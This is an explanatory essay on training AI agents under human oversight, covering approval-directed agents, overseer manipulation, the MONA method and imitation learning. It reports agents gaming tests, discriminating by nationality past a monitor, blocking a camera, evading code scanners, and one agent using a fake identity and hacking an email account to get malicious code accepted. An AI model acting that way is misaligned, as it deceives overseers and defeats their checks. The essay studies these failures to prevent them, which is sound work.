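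These tasks reward conduct rather than success, which gives some support to rewarding means. But Anthropic did not compare step supervision with outcome rewards, and much of its remedy is to repair or remove exploitable training tasks, as defenders of outcome rewards would recommend. Its tests of monitoring also suggest that reading an agent's steps can mislead an overseer. In the worst incident, a monitoring model flagged about half of the agent's actions when it could not see the agent's written reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

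## The case for agents that do what an overseer would approve

Step supervision applies an overseer's judgment during training, which leaves open what guides the agent's choices afterwards. Paul Christiano, who went on to help invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings, proposed making the overseer's judgment part of how the agent chooses. Christiano (2014), in *Approval directed agents*, describes a person called Hugh and a machine called Arthur. For each action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered that action at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

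chosen action = the action a that maximises E[Hugh's rating of a after long consideration]

The E stands for an expected value, which is the average of the ratings Hugh might give, weighted by the probability Arthur assigns to each. Hugh usually doesn't rate any actions. In the version that is easiest to picture, Arthur contains a system that answers questions in plain English. A program queries this system about how Hugh would rate each possible action, from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

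Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which picks actions for their outcomes. In chess, a goal-directed agent should play moves that are actually good, while Arthur plays moves that Hugh would think are good. Christiano accepts that the quality of Arthur's decisions therefore cannot exceed "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability", because an action has to look good to both of them. If Hugh would mistake a winning sacrifice for a blunder, Arthur won't play it. Silver and Sutton object to human prejudgement for the same reason.

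Hugh might still want Arthur in order to automate work, since Hugh's predicted judgment can direct many machines while he is away. The imagined Hugh can also think about a decision for longer, and in much finer detail, than the real one has time to. For example, he could rate a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of its final move. If the program makes billions of these choices a second and each one reflects careful thought, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh.

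Christiano also lets the imagined Hugh use assistants, powerful computers and hindsight. Hindsight fits poorly with the rest of the proposal, because a rater who knows how an action turned out may rate the result instead of the action.

### Careless overseers and wrong goals

According to Christiano, choosing by approval should be easier to specify than choosing by outcome. Judging outcomes for a very capable agent would in principle require evaluating the entire future of the universe, while judging a modest agent's next action is a much smaller task. Developers could therefore start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthen both together. The agent, Arthur, could advise the overseer, Hugh, on how to oversee better, or could oversee its own successor. This works only if each overseer can recognise real improvements, which a later section examines.

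His safety argument concerns small mistakes by the designer. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction, because correction would get in the way of the goal. If Hugh is apathetic and would evaluate actions only superficially, Arthur would do lazy work, which somebody would notice, rather than energetically pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Similarly, if Arthur turns out to be smarter than expected, the extra intelligence is wasted, which developers can fix by trial and error.

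Christiano makes an exception for an overseer who approves of actions that conceal the mistake. The exception may matter more than his example suggests, because laziness is an unusually harmless fault in an overseer. If a manager reliably prefers reassuring reports to worrying ones, an agent that predicts the manager's ratings will write reassuring reports, which will hide the problem that should have led someone to correct the ratings.

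The design also requires its builders to decide little in advance. A goal-directed system built with the wrong goal, or with a bad rule for making decisions under uncertainty, might never correct it. In an unforeseen situation, Arthur does whatever Hugh would most approve of. If Hugh would approve, Arthur can also look for flaws in its own design and change how it reasons or who oversees it.

Christiano later grouped approval-directed agents with others, such as agents that imitate their users, as "act-based" agents, which aim to do what their users want in the near term. He argued that even a crude model of a person is enough to predict that the person would not approve of being killed. An agent with a roughly right model would also tend to ask what to do and to avoid manipulating anyone, which would give its users the chance to correct its remaining errors. The one drawback he saw in all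 act-based agents is that they have only as much foresight as the people they serve.

Giving the imagined Hugh more time to think should improve his judgment, but Christiano worries that after a very long time Hugh might stop caring about the real world or become convinced that he lives in a simulation. Christiano thinks a few hours at a desk under normal conditions would be much safer. A botched description of "Hugh" could also pick out another mind with its own aims, which would have a motive to approve of actions that only look reasonable to the real Hugh. This worries Christiano less, because he expects most botched descriptions to fail harmlessly.

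### A bridge that might collapse

Even a wise and attentive overseer can rate actions in a way that leads Arthur into danger. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold.

Suppose Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Crossing the bridge is best if it is sound, which is 99% likely, and waiting is best if it isn't. Crossing therefore has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, while waiting has 0.01. Arthur crosses, however terrible a collapse would be, because an action's expected rating depends only on how likely it is to be best and not on how bad a mistake would be.

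Hugh can fix this by grading outcomes according to how good or bad they are. Suppose a collapse is 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay. If a safe crossing gets 1 and a collapse gets 0, waiting gets 0.999. Crossing has a 1% risk of collapse, so its expected rating is still 0.99, and Arthur now waits. This works only if the penalty for waiting is below 0.01. If Hugh gave waiting 0.95, which looks like a mild penalty, Arthur would cross.

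Another fix is for Hugh to rate the decision by what Arthur knew when making it. Hugh then rates crossing highly only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe, and marks down a lucky gamble.

| How Hugh rates | Expected rating for crossing | Expected rating for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Best action 1, all others 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Graded: safe crossing 1, waiting 0.999, collapse 0 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
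| By Arthur's knowledge, if Hugh thinks a 1% risk too high | 0 | 1 |

Christiano thinks Hugh should probably both grade actions and rate them by what Arthur knew. Each repair is harder for Hugh than picking the best action was. To grade actions, he has to compare the sizes of different harms, so his ratings again depend a good deal on judgments about outcomes. To rate them by Arthur's knowledge, he has to understand what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities it had considered.

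The difficulty exists only because Arthur is unsure what Hugh would say. If Arthur could predict Hugh perfectly, it would do what Hugh would instruct, and ratings of 1 and 0 would be enough. Since no real agent will always predict correctly, Christiano suggests that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes give the top rating to stopping and asking the real Hugh. Christiano would have Arthur ask even when it already knows the answer, so that it also asks when it wrongly thinks it knows.

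### Today's overseer or tomorrow's

An agent that seeks high ratings might try to change the person who gives them. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) calls a version of this the "easy problem of wireheading". Wireheading means seizing control of one's own reward signal. A standard reinforcement learning agent tries to predict the reward it will receive and acts to maximise it. If it can edit the scoring program to return a million points, it will predict a reward of a million for doing so.

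Demski's "observation-utility agents" avoid this by scoring every plan with their current utility program, rather than by predicting what the program will return later. If the current program counts apples collected, a plan to rewrite the program gets a low score because it collects no apples.

Replacing the scoring program with a human judge makes the problem harder, because an agent that maximises a person's future evaluation has a reason to deceive or brainwash that person. Byrnes (March 2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, explains that Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading and reads Christiano's proposal as the same remedy applied to this case, with the current human evaluating the plans.

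Suppose that Hugh, the overseer, would today rate honest work 0.8 and brainwashing him 0.1, but would rate the brainwashing 1 once brainwashed. An agent that maximises the rating it eventually receives will brainwash him, because that earns 1 instead of 0.8. If the agent instead chooses the action that Hugh rates highest today, it will do the honest work.

The distinction is harder to maintain if Arthur has to learn what Hugh approves of from ratings Hugh enters afterwards. Christiano argues that Arthur would still not try to manipulate those ratings, because it only predicts what Hugh will say about each action. He adds that the result depends on what Arthur predicts about its own behaviour.

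The same numbers show why, if we suppose that a brainwashed Hugh rates honest work 0 and brainwashing 1. Let p be the probability Arthur assigns to ending up brainwashing Hugh. The expected rating is 0.8(1 − p) for honest work and 0.1(1 − p) + p for brainwashing, so honest work rates higher as long as p is below about 0.41. Above that, Arthur thinks a brainwashed Hugh is likely enough to give the rating that it chooses brainwashing, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling. Decoupled approval, described in the previous section, fails in a similar case, when tampering favours one particular action instead of raising every rating equally. Christiano thought learning from examples was promising but said he would not want to use it where the stakes were high.

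### Pride in one's honesty

Byrnes, whose reconstruction of Karnofsky's proposal appeared earlier, defends approval-directed agents, although he has never believed that the training methods Christiano later developed for building them could produce a very powerful AI. In those methods, people and AI systems together oversee stronger systems. The idea of consulting the present overseer might work without those methods, and Byrnes thinks human psychology already contains an example.

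His example is Alex, who takes pride in being honest and greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval. He could probably get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest, and if the trick worked, Hugh would be impressed. But Alex often imagines how Hugh would react to things, and as soon as he thinks of the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. This makes the plan feel bad to Alex, so he drops it.

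In Byrnes's account, the pleasant feeling that comes with pride is an innate reward in the brain, which he calls "Approval Reward". Alex gets the reward while considering a plan, and it depends on how the imagined Hugh sees that plan, so Alex cannot earn it by later fooling the real Hugh. Byrnes concludes that consulting a present overseer is compatible in practice with powerful general intelligence, since people already do it.

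The example shows that such a motive can exist, but not that it usually outweighs others, and Byrnes grants that Alex might deceive Hugh if other motives are stronger than his pride. One reader thought that people in philosophy and long-term strategy mostly wanted the approval of other living people, and could think of nobody there who worked mainly for the imagined approval of fictional or historical characters. Byrnes replied that some people sometimes act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that those they care about most will despise them for it. A few such people are enough for his purpose, because he wants to learn how a brain can do this at all. Another reader suggested that the feeling might partly be a proxy for the practical benefits of cooperation, since Hugh could turn against Alex if he learned of the deception.

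He leaves open two problems that he takes from Demski. A real person cannot sit inside the agent and inspect its plans. A person considers several plans a second, while a useful AI workforce might need billions or trillions of evaluations, expressed in terms that no person can read. The agent therefore needs a learned substitute for its overseer, and the substitute will sometimes disagree with the real person. Alex has the same difficulty, because he acts on his belief about what Hugh values, and that belief may be mistaken. The reader who doubted that imagined approval drives many people also asked what would correct an imagined approver who had drifted away from what is good, since nothing in the arrangement provides feedback.

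The other problem is competence. Once the agent uses an imagined overseer to judge plans within its own thinking, it is limited by what that overseer knows. Byrnes imagines an AI inventing new nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up to sound impenetrable. The overseer doesn't understand the phrase and so can't judge whether the plan is good. Christiano admits that the agent is limited by the lesser of its own ability and Hugh's, and in this case Hugh's is close to zero.

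Byrnes answers "I don't know" when asked, in effect, whether the analogy with pride solves either problem. That seems fair. The analogy makes the mechanism more believable, but someone can be proud of their honesty without being able to judge a plan they don't understand.

### Choosing the highest-rated action is still maximising

Critics have doubted from the start that approval-direction is a real alternative to pursuing a goal, because Arthur computes a number for every action and takes the action with the highest. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects several versions of this complaint, including "Approval-maximization is still taking the action that argmaxes some score". To "argmax" a score is to pick the option that scores highest. If the score is Hugh's approval, Arthur would seem to have a reason to trick Hugh.

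Consulting the present Hugh solves only part of this problem. Arthur gains nothing by changing Hugh's mind later, but it still does best by finding an action that Hugh would rate too highly now. This risk grows with the number of actions Arthur considers. Suppose one action in a million is harmful but sounds so good that Hugh would give it full marks. An agent choosing among ten random actions has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of encountering one. An agent searching through ten million will almost certainly find one, and it must then choose that action over any honest one that Hugh would rate lower.

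Christiano replies that approval should also guide the agent's internal decisions. Arthur has to decide which calculations to run and which options to look for. If it makes those decisions in whatever way best predicts or raises Hugh's rating, it is still goal-directed internally. An internally approval-directed Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. Hugh would not approve of searching through millions of actions for ones he misjudges, so Arthur never starts that search. If an action earned approval through Hugh's mistake, that would not be "approval for approved reasons".

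One objection is that the need for approval never ends, because working out whether Hugh would approve is itself a calculation that needs approving. Christiano agrees that it has to stop somewhere. Any program, including a goal-directed one, moves a number from one part of its memory to another because that is the next instruction. At the lowest levels, both kinds of agent follow simple rules. Their designers or their training selected those rules for producing approved actions in an approval-directed agent and useful outcomes in a goal-directed one.

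The reply makes the argument depend largely on Hugh's judgment of very small steps. A search that would worry him if he saw it whole may consist of calculations that each look harmless. Christiano assumes that if Hugh is coherent and approves good individual steps, he will also approve of the overall behaviour they produce. Christiano acknowledges that a system built from approved parts may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, but sees this as an advantage because it lets the system outperform its overseer. That subtlety also makes it harder for Hugh to tell whether the assumption holds.

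IssaRice lists further replies from Christiano. Catastrophic actions should look obviously bad to an overseer, and an overseer much smarter than the agent should be able to spot the subtler ones. Arthur also chooses one action at a time, so a long scheme to brainwash Hugh would go ahead only if each step earned high approval on its own. IssaRice notes that this protection depends on what counts as a single action, since Christiano sometimes treats something as large as "help me stay in control" as one. IssaRice also lists a worry that approval at the outer level cannot resolve. If the best way to predict Hugh involves building a part of Arthur that pursues its own goals, that part might eventually override the rule meant to govern it.

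Christiano thought the most important question for further research was probably whether people could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed parts. He said only that the answer probably depended on how AI developed. He was cautiously optimistic that an approval-directed agent, even without an extremely powerful overseer, would be as useful as a goal-directed one, and that people could define approval by examples.

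### Models that learn to game their grading

AI developed in a direction that Christiano considered unpromising in his 2014 essay. He doubted that developers could get an approval-directed agent by searching through possible agents as black boxes and keeping those that behaved well, partly because an agent that maximised reported approval in test cases might not do so elsewhere. He later came to think that approval-directed agents could probably emerge from such a search or from gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train today's neural networks.

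Training on human ratings made approval central to commercial AI, but it did not settle whether the resulting models aim for approval, deserve it or merely obtain it. In November 2026 Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a public series organised by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that both men consider this training a temporary fix, because it gives a model an incentive to score highly and does not teach it to help people. As models become more complex, they learn to game the grading.

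Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent tried to win approval by setting up a second identity, posing as a user of the product, and arguing that the request was reasonable. According to Field, it also hacked the maintainer's email. We can't tell from one incident which part of the agent's training led to this. But an agent following Arthur's rule would have rejected the plan before posting anything, provided its overseer would condemn such deception.

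He opened the lectures by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) records in *Driverless*. By a takeover he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals and running events on Earth, with people powerless to stop them. Better grading is only part of his answer. According to Patel's (2026) introduction to the interview *Paul Christiano*, he expects fixes for reward hacks and better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under human control.

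## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval (MONA)

Each time Christiano's approval-directed agent acts, it has to predict how a thoughtful overseer would rate its options. MONA uses approval only during training, as part of the reward. Rohin Shah, one of the method's designers, traces the idea to Christiano, partly by way of Jonathan Uesato, who worked on decoupled approval. Shah also agrees that Byrnes set out the same idea after his exchange with Karnofsky. Farquhar and colleagues turned it into an exact training objective and tested it in three experiments.

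MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacks even when the overseer would not recognise one. This means giving up plans that work well for reasons no person can follow.

### Three things an action can maximise

An agent in situation s takes an action a, which leads to a new situation s′. Ordinary training, purely myopic training and MONA differ in what the action should maximise:

Ordinary: r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

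Myopic: r(s, a)

MONA: rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Ordinary training scores an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of the situation it leads to. That value is given by the value function V, which training estimates from the rewards that followed in earlier attempts. Myopic training uses only the immediate reward. In chess, where the only reward comes at the end, an agent trained this way would learn nothing about any move except the last.

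MONA makes up for short-sighted training with a human forecast of how useful an action will be later. The overseer's approval, rᴬ, reflects this forecast, and rᴵ is the immediate reward from the environment.

The change to the software is small. The agent attempts the whole task as usual. The developers then split the record of the attempt into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run their normal training algorithm as though every step were a complete task.

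Short-sighted training can still produce far-sighted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy. This policy is optimal for the environment's own reward. If that reward has a loophole, the best policy exploits it, and an overseer who forecast the reward perfectly would approve the first step of the exploit. MONA's safety therefore depends on overseers approving what they consider useful, even when something else would score better.

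### When a lower mark changes nothing

The programming task, in which the agent writes tests and then a program to pass them, shows why step scores alone are not enough. Suppose the overseer notices that trivial tests are slightly worse, scoring them 0.85 and thorough ones 0.90. The agent's program then passes 60% of the tests if they are thorough and all of them if they are trivial. For simplicity, both steps carry equal weight and there is no discounting.

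| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's score for the tests | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Share of tests the program passes | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Credit for writing the tests, full horizon | 1.50 | 1.85 |
| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Full-horizon training favours the trivial tests. The overseer saw the fault and deducted 0.05, but the agent gains 0.40 in later reward by choosing these tests. To reverse the preference, the overseer would have to score the trivial tests below 0.50, and would need to know how much easier they make the next step to choose a penalty that large. Discounting would reverse the preference only with a discount factor below 0.125, at which later rewards hardly count.

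MONA favours the thorough tests by 0.05, and any positive difference would be enough. Once the tests are written, training on the second step rewards the agent for passing more of them. The agent can still gain 40% by becoming a better programmer if the tests are thorough, but it has nothing to learn if they are trivial.

MONA still depends on the overseer's judgment. If the overseer scored the trivial tests higher, MONA would teach the agent to write them. If the overseer scored both kinds the same, MONA would favor neither, and the agent would probably keep writing the kind of tests it wrote before training. The real experiment was closer to the second case, because the scoring ignored coverage.

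### What the agent has reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues generalise the argument with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each action, situation or reward to whatever it directly affects. They use a criterion from earlier work on such diagrams, under which an agent has a "control incentive" over something exactly when a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward the action is supposed to maximise.

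Under ordinary training, the action aᵢ produces a situation sᵢ, which affects the next situation, and so on to any later reward rⱼ:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

Every later reward counts towards the action, so the agent has a control incentive over every situation and reward from that point to the end of the task. Under MONA, only two paths end in a reward that counts:

aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴵ

aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴬ

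It follows directly, as the theorem states, that when a MONA agent takes an action, it has a control incentive over the immediate reward, the approval and the situation the action immediately produces, but not over any later situation or reward. The program's pass rate is a later reward, so the agent has no incentive to influence it when writing the tests.

The tests still affect the pass rate, because MONA leaves the agent's influence on the future in place and removes only the credit for using it. The proof also requires that approval not depend on later situations. If the overseer waited to see how the program did before approving the tests, this would add a new path to the diagram. A later section examines this case.

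A MONA agent is rewarded for approval, so it earns extra reward from an action that makes the overseer overrate that action, provided the deception works within a single step. The theorem therefore does not protect against an agent that misleads its overseer about the action under review.

### Ten copies of the same test

For the programming experiment, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 short problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. The model already did well on such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They repeated the training with several random seeds, which vary the order of the data and the model's random choices.

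After 300 to 400 training steps, both the full-horizon agent and the MONA agent made fewer obvious mistakes, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem required a program that capitalises the first and last letters of every word in a text. The full-horizon agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested phrases, single letters and a string containing only a space.

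By about 500 steps, the full-horizon agent was clearly hacking. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote a program that returned the list unchanged and repeated the same test ten times, with the numbers 1 to 5 already in order. Later it settled on repeating one test ten times and writing a program that always gave the same answer. The MONA agent's program called Python's built-in sorting function. Differences like this explain why the MONA agent did better on the held-back tests despite its lower training score.

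Both agents tried multi-step hacks during training. This matters because an agent that never comes across a hack looks safe under any training method. In early versions of the experiment, the model was so unlikely to hack that ordinary training also produced safe behaviour.

Because of the bad-programmer instruction, some of the improvement may be the model recovering skills it already had. The overseer was the same model without the instruction, so it was more capable than the agent it supervised, whereas MONA is ultimately meant for superhuman agents. Shah thinks a weaker overseer could have worked, since it only had to judge whether each test was valid and correct.

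The MONA agent needed a separate defence against single-step hacks. Its program sometimes stored the answers to the tests in a long chain of conditions. This wasn't worthwhile because programs lost 0.002 points per character, so 100 extra characters lowered the score as much as failing two of the ten tests. The same deduction probably made the full-horizon agent's hack more attractive, since returning a list unchanged takes less code than sorting it.

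### A fair decision that scores lower

In the second experiment, the agent summarised an application for a $5,000 loan, then accepted or rejected it using only that summary. A separate language model monitored the summary and deducted up to 1 point for direct or indirect references to the applicant's nationality. The agent then earned 1 point if its decision matched the label in the data and lost 1 point if it didn't.

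The researchers constructed the data so that discriminating by nationality would earn more reward. They labelled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. They then made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. Cash flow therefore predicted the label 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. An agent that relied on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision, while one that used nationality could average 1.

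Across five random seeds, the full-horizon agent's decisions scored well above 0.4 and close to perfect, while the monitor's deductions stayed below 0.002. To test whether nationality was responsible, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including the correct label. The agent's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions had come to depend on nationality, a dependence the monitor had barely penalized.

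The MONA agent scored about 0.4, the best possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not change its score. The monitor did not flag this agent either. A developer who could see only the decision scores and the monitor's record would have chosen the agent that discriminated.

The scoring was identical in both cases, so the difference came from which steps each reward reinforced. Under full-horizon training, a correct decision also reinforced the summary that preceded it. Under MONA, the summary's only reward was the monitor's score, and the agent learned to decide well from whatever summary it had written. The monitor supplied very little foresight, since it checked the summary for one fault and not for usefulness to a lender. The agent still reached the fair limit, presumably because the language model could already write a usable summary.

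### A box in front of the camera

Both language-model tasks had only two steps. To study longer hacks, the researchers used Camera Dropbox, a simulated four-by-four grid where an agent moves around and can push two boxes. There is a hole in one corner, and a camera points towards it along the bottom row. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for every step. An attempt ends when the camera sees a box fall in, or after 50 steps.

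An agent can cheat by pushing a box in front of the camera first, which lets it put both boxes in the hole. It earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step, so if the intended solution takes 10 steps and the hack takes 20, the first earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the second earns 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. A separate true score, which the agent never sees, adds 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second, so the hack's true score is 1 − 1 − 0.2 = −0.2.

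To simulate an overseer with good foresight, the researchers computed a policy that always did the task properly. They set the approval for each action to the future value of the resulting situation under that policy, measured by the true score. Blocking the camera made a proper solution take longer, so it earned lower approval than heading straight for the hole.

The MONA team then trained neural networks with a common reinforcement learning algorithm, ten times with ordinary training and ten times with MONA. Heath (2026) gives the final rates in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using data the team released. Under ordinary training, the agent hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. Under MONA, it never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

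These figures assume a perfect overseer. Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the approval, using an exact planning method that let them set the optimisation horizon anywhere from one step to the whole attempt. With accurate approval, an agent with a one-step horizon did the task as intended. As the errors grew, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with large errors some horizon gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, an agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, though it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. These results fit the researchers' view that safety comes mostly from the short horizon and competence mostly from the approval.

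In the earlier runs, MONA might have worked only by keeping agents from discovering the hack, so a further test started with an agent that always hacked. Training with MONA replaced the hack with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach an untrained agent. The researchers published the best of three runs and reported that the others looked similar.

In another experiment, ordinary training did not produce the collusion that MONA was meant to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of signalling their limits to each other, from stating them outright to hiding them in the size of a bid, but they always drifted back to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the training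 setup, which had to update several agents over much longer episodes.

### How large a step and how long a horizon

MONA prevents only multi-step hacks, so its value depends on single-step hacks being easier to handle. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a single action offers fewer ways to fool an evaluator or interfere with a sensor. A long plan can use its early steps to reach situations that no person has encountered, which makes the later steps hard to judge. Developers can also limit the harm any one step does by keeping steps small. The researchers expect most single-step hacks to be useless rather than dangerous. These claims are plausible, but none of the three experiments tests them.

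Many tasks have a natural step, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Under the researchers' rule, a step should be safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable harm by itself, so a weak agent might be able to take long steps. For a computer-using agent of modest ability, Shah suggested perhaps 100 clicks or similar actions per step. For a strongly superhuman agent, the safe size is unknown and could be very small.

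Instead of lengthening the step, a developer can lengthen the horizon. The latest version of the paper does this by counting the environment's rewards over a fixed window and adding a single approval at the end. With a three-step window, training an action at time t maximises

rᴵₜ + γrᴵₜ₊₁ + γ²rᴵₜ₊₂ + approval for what follows

A window of one step gives MONA, and a window as long as the task gives ordinary training. Adding the approval only once makes sense because the approval is a forecast of everything after the window. If every step in the window added its own forecast, the total would count the same future benefits several times.

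A reward outside the window can still influence an action indirectly. Suppose a task has three steps and the window covers two. The third reward doesn't count towards the first action, but it does count towards the second, so it affects how the agent learns to act at the second step. The first action's training depends on how well the agent does at that step, so the third reward influences the first action too. The researchers find this influence hard to predict, but they think it is probably milder than optimising for the third reward directly.

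A longer horizon does not always mean a higher score, either. The researchers describe a task where an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. This can happen if one route pays 1, −10 and 100 and the other pays −1, 10 and −100, because the first looks better after one step and the second looks better after two. For similar reasons, an agent can carry out a hack longer than its horizon. If the first few steps happen to look good for some other reason, the agent may take them without planning the hack, and then only the remaining steps have to fit within its horizon.

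Even so, longer horizons in Camera Dropbox mostly improved performance and led to more hacking, as expected. Larger grids did not change this. In another variation, the researchers used four partly transparent boxes and varied whether an agent needed one, two or three to block the camera. Hacks that required more boxes appeared only at longer horizons. A developer could therefore set the horizon just short of the simplest hack, but would need to know how many steps that hack takes. Since MONA is meant for hacks that nobody has foreseen, the researchers recommend a cautious guess.

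### When its designers would use it

Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA offers no guarantees, even with perfect training. Each step of a harmful plan might look best to the overseer on its own merits. In Camera Dropbox, an overseer who liked to see boxes lined up along a wall might approve every push in a sequence that ends up blocking the camera. A trained agent might also have goals that differ from its reward, and choose an action because it commits the agent's later steps to those goals. MONA does not reward such a choice, but it can't rule it out.

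In early 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for systems at the time, because ordinary training by design earns more measured reward than MONA, and they thought serious reward hacking was still rare enough to detect and correct. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

They expected this advice to become outdated, because training an agent against a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor. In their example, an agent that earns money by using a computer discovers that it can send people ransomware, which locks their files until they pay. At first, a scanner that checks outgoing code catches this. If the developers then penalise the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, ordinary full-horizon training may teach it to compress the code so the scanner no longer recognises it. Under MONA, the money arrives too late to reinforce the attack, and the overseer sees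 no more use in compressing the code than in leaving it alone. This protection assumes that the profit comes in a later step. If one step covered both the attack and the payment, MONA would reinforce it as readily as ordinary training would, unless the overseer noticed.

The researchers compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. They would consider using MONA early where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They warn against full-horizon training with a monitor's score in the reward, unless the developer can accept an agent that learns to evade the monitor.

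*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the independent evaluator METR's finding that reward hacking was increasingly evident in early and mid 2025. In one set of results in the report, instructions did little to stop it. The hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt, 70% when the prompt added "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when it asked for only methods the designer probably intended. These figures strengthen the case for changing what training rewards, but they are weaker evidence for MONA in particular because they do not separate multi-step hacks from single-step ones.

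As of December 2026, no laboratory appears to have reported using MONA to train a model it has released. When a reader asked in 2025 why companies had not adopted it, Shah declined to speculate in public about his employer's industry. He said that the core team had moved on to other work and that he would like others to try more realistic tasks. The team had tried some, but at the time it struggled to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. Heath, an independent researcher, has since revisited Camera Dropbox and replaced the perfect overseer with one that learns from data. A later section discusses the resulting drop in performance.

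## Imitating human methods and how far it can go

MONA lets an agent search for the single action its overseer will rate most highly. Imitation removes even that search, because the only approved means are the ones a person would use. The imitator isn't rewarded for results, so it has no incentive to cheat to improve them. Its safety depends on how closely it matches the demonstrator's behavior, including in situations the demonstrator never faced.

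### Why a faithful copy should be safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, start from the claims that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any person. Better training should make this less likely, because it pushes the system towards behaviour indistinguishable from a human's.

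The historical claim is weak evidence about what a person with superhuman abilities would do, because nobody has had the means to take over the world. Cohen and Hutter argue more convincingly that an imitator would lack such abilities. A language model that continues a story about a conquering superintelligence will write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know a plan that would work.

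Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter answer suppose that some part of the imitator develops its own goals. That part might predict people faithfully during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would have no reason to think about a world that lasts beyond the next training adjustment. Its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of whichever part predicts human behaviour. Because that job is trivial, they argue, training should replace the part with something simpler or put it to better use. They concede that this argument is not conclusive.

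### An imitator that asks for help

Real imitators make mistakes, and a mistake in an unfamiliar situation could be serious. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give the strongest formal version of the safety argument, for an imitator that acts alone only when it is confident:

1. The imitator keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator and gives more weight to those that have predicted the demonstrator's choices well.
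2. It sets aside candidates whose weight is too low, using a threshold called α.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives.
4. These probabilities add up to less than 1 when the candidates disagree. With the leftover probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two candidates remain. One assigns probability 0.7 to waiting and 0.3 to acting, and the other assigns 0.5 to each. The imitator waits with probability 0.5, acts with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2.

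If the true model is among the remaining candidates, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. Asking the demonstrator adds slightly to the total, so an action the demonstrator takes 1% of the time has a probability of at most 1% from the imitator's own choices plus 0.2 × 1% from the demonstrator's answers, or 1.2%. An action the demonstrator would never take still has zero probability.

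Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model remains a candidate forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that probability is at least 99.9%. They also prove that the imitator asks for help less often over time. In a simulated travel agency, the imitator recommended restaurants to fussy clients who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit.

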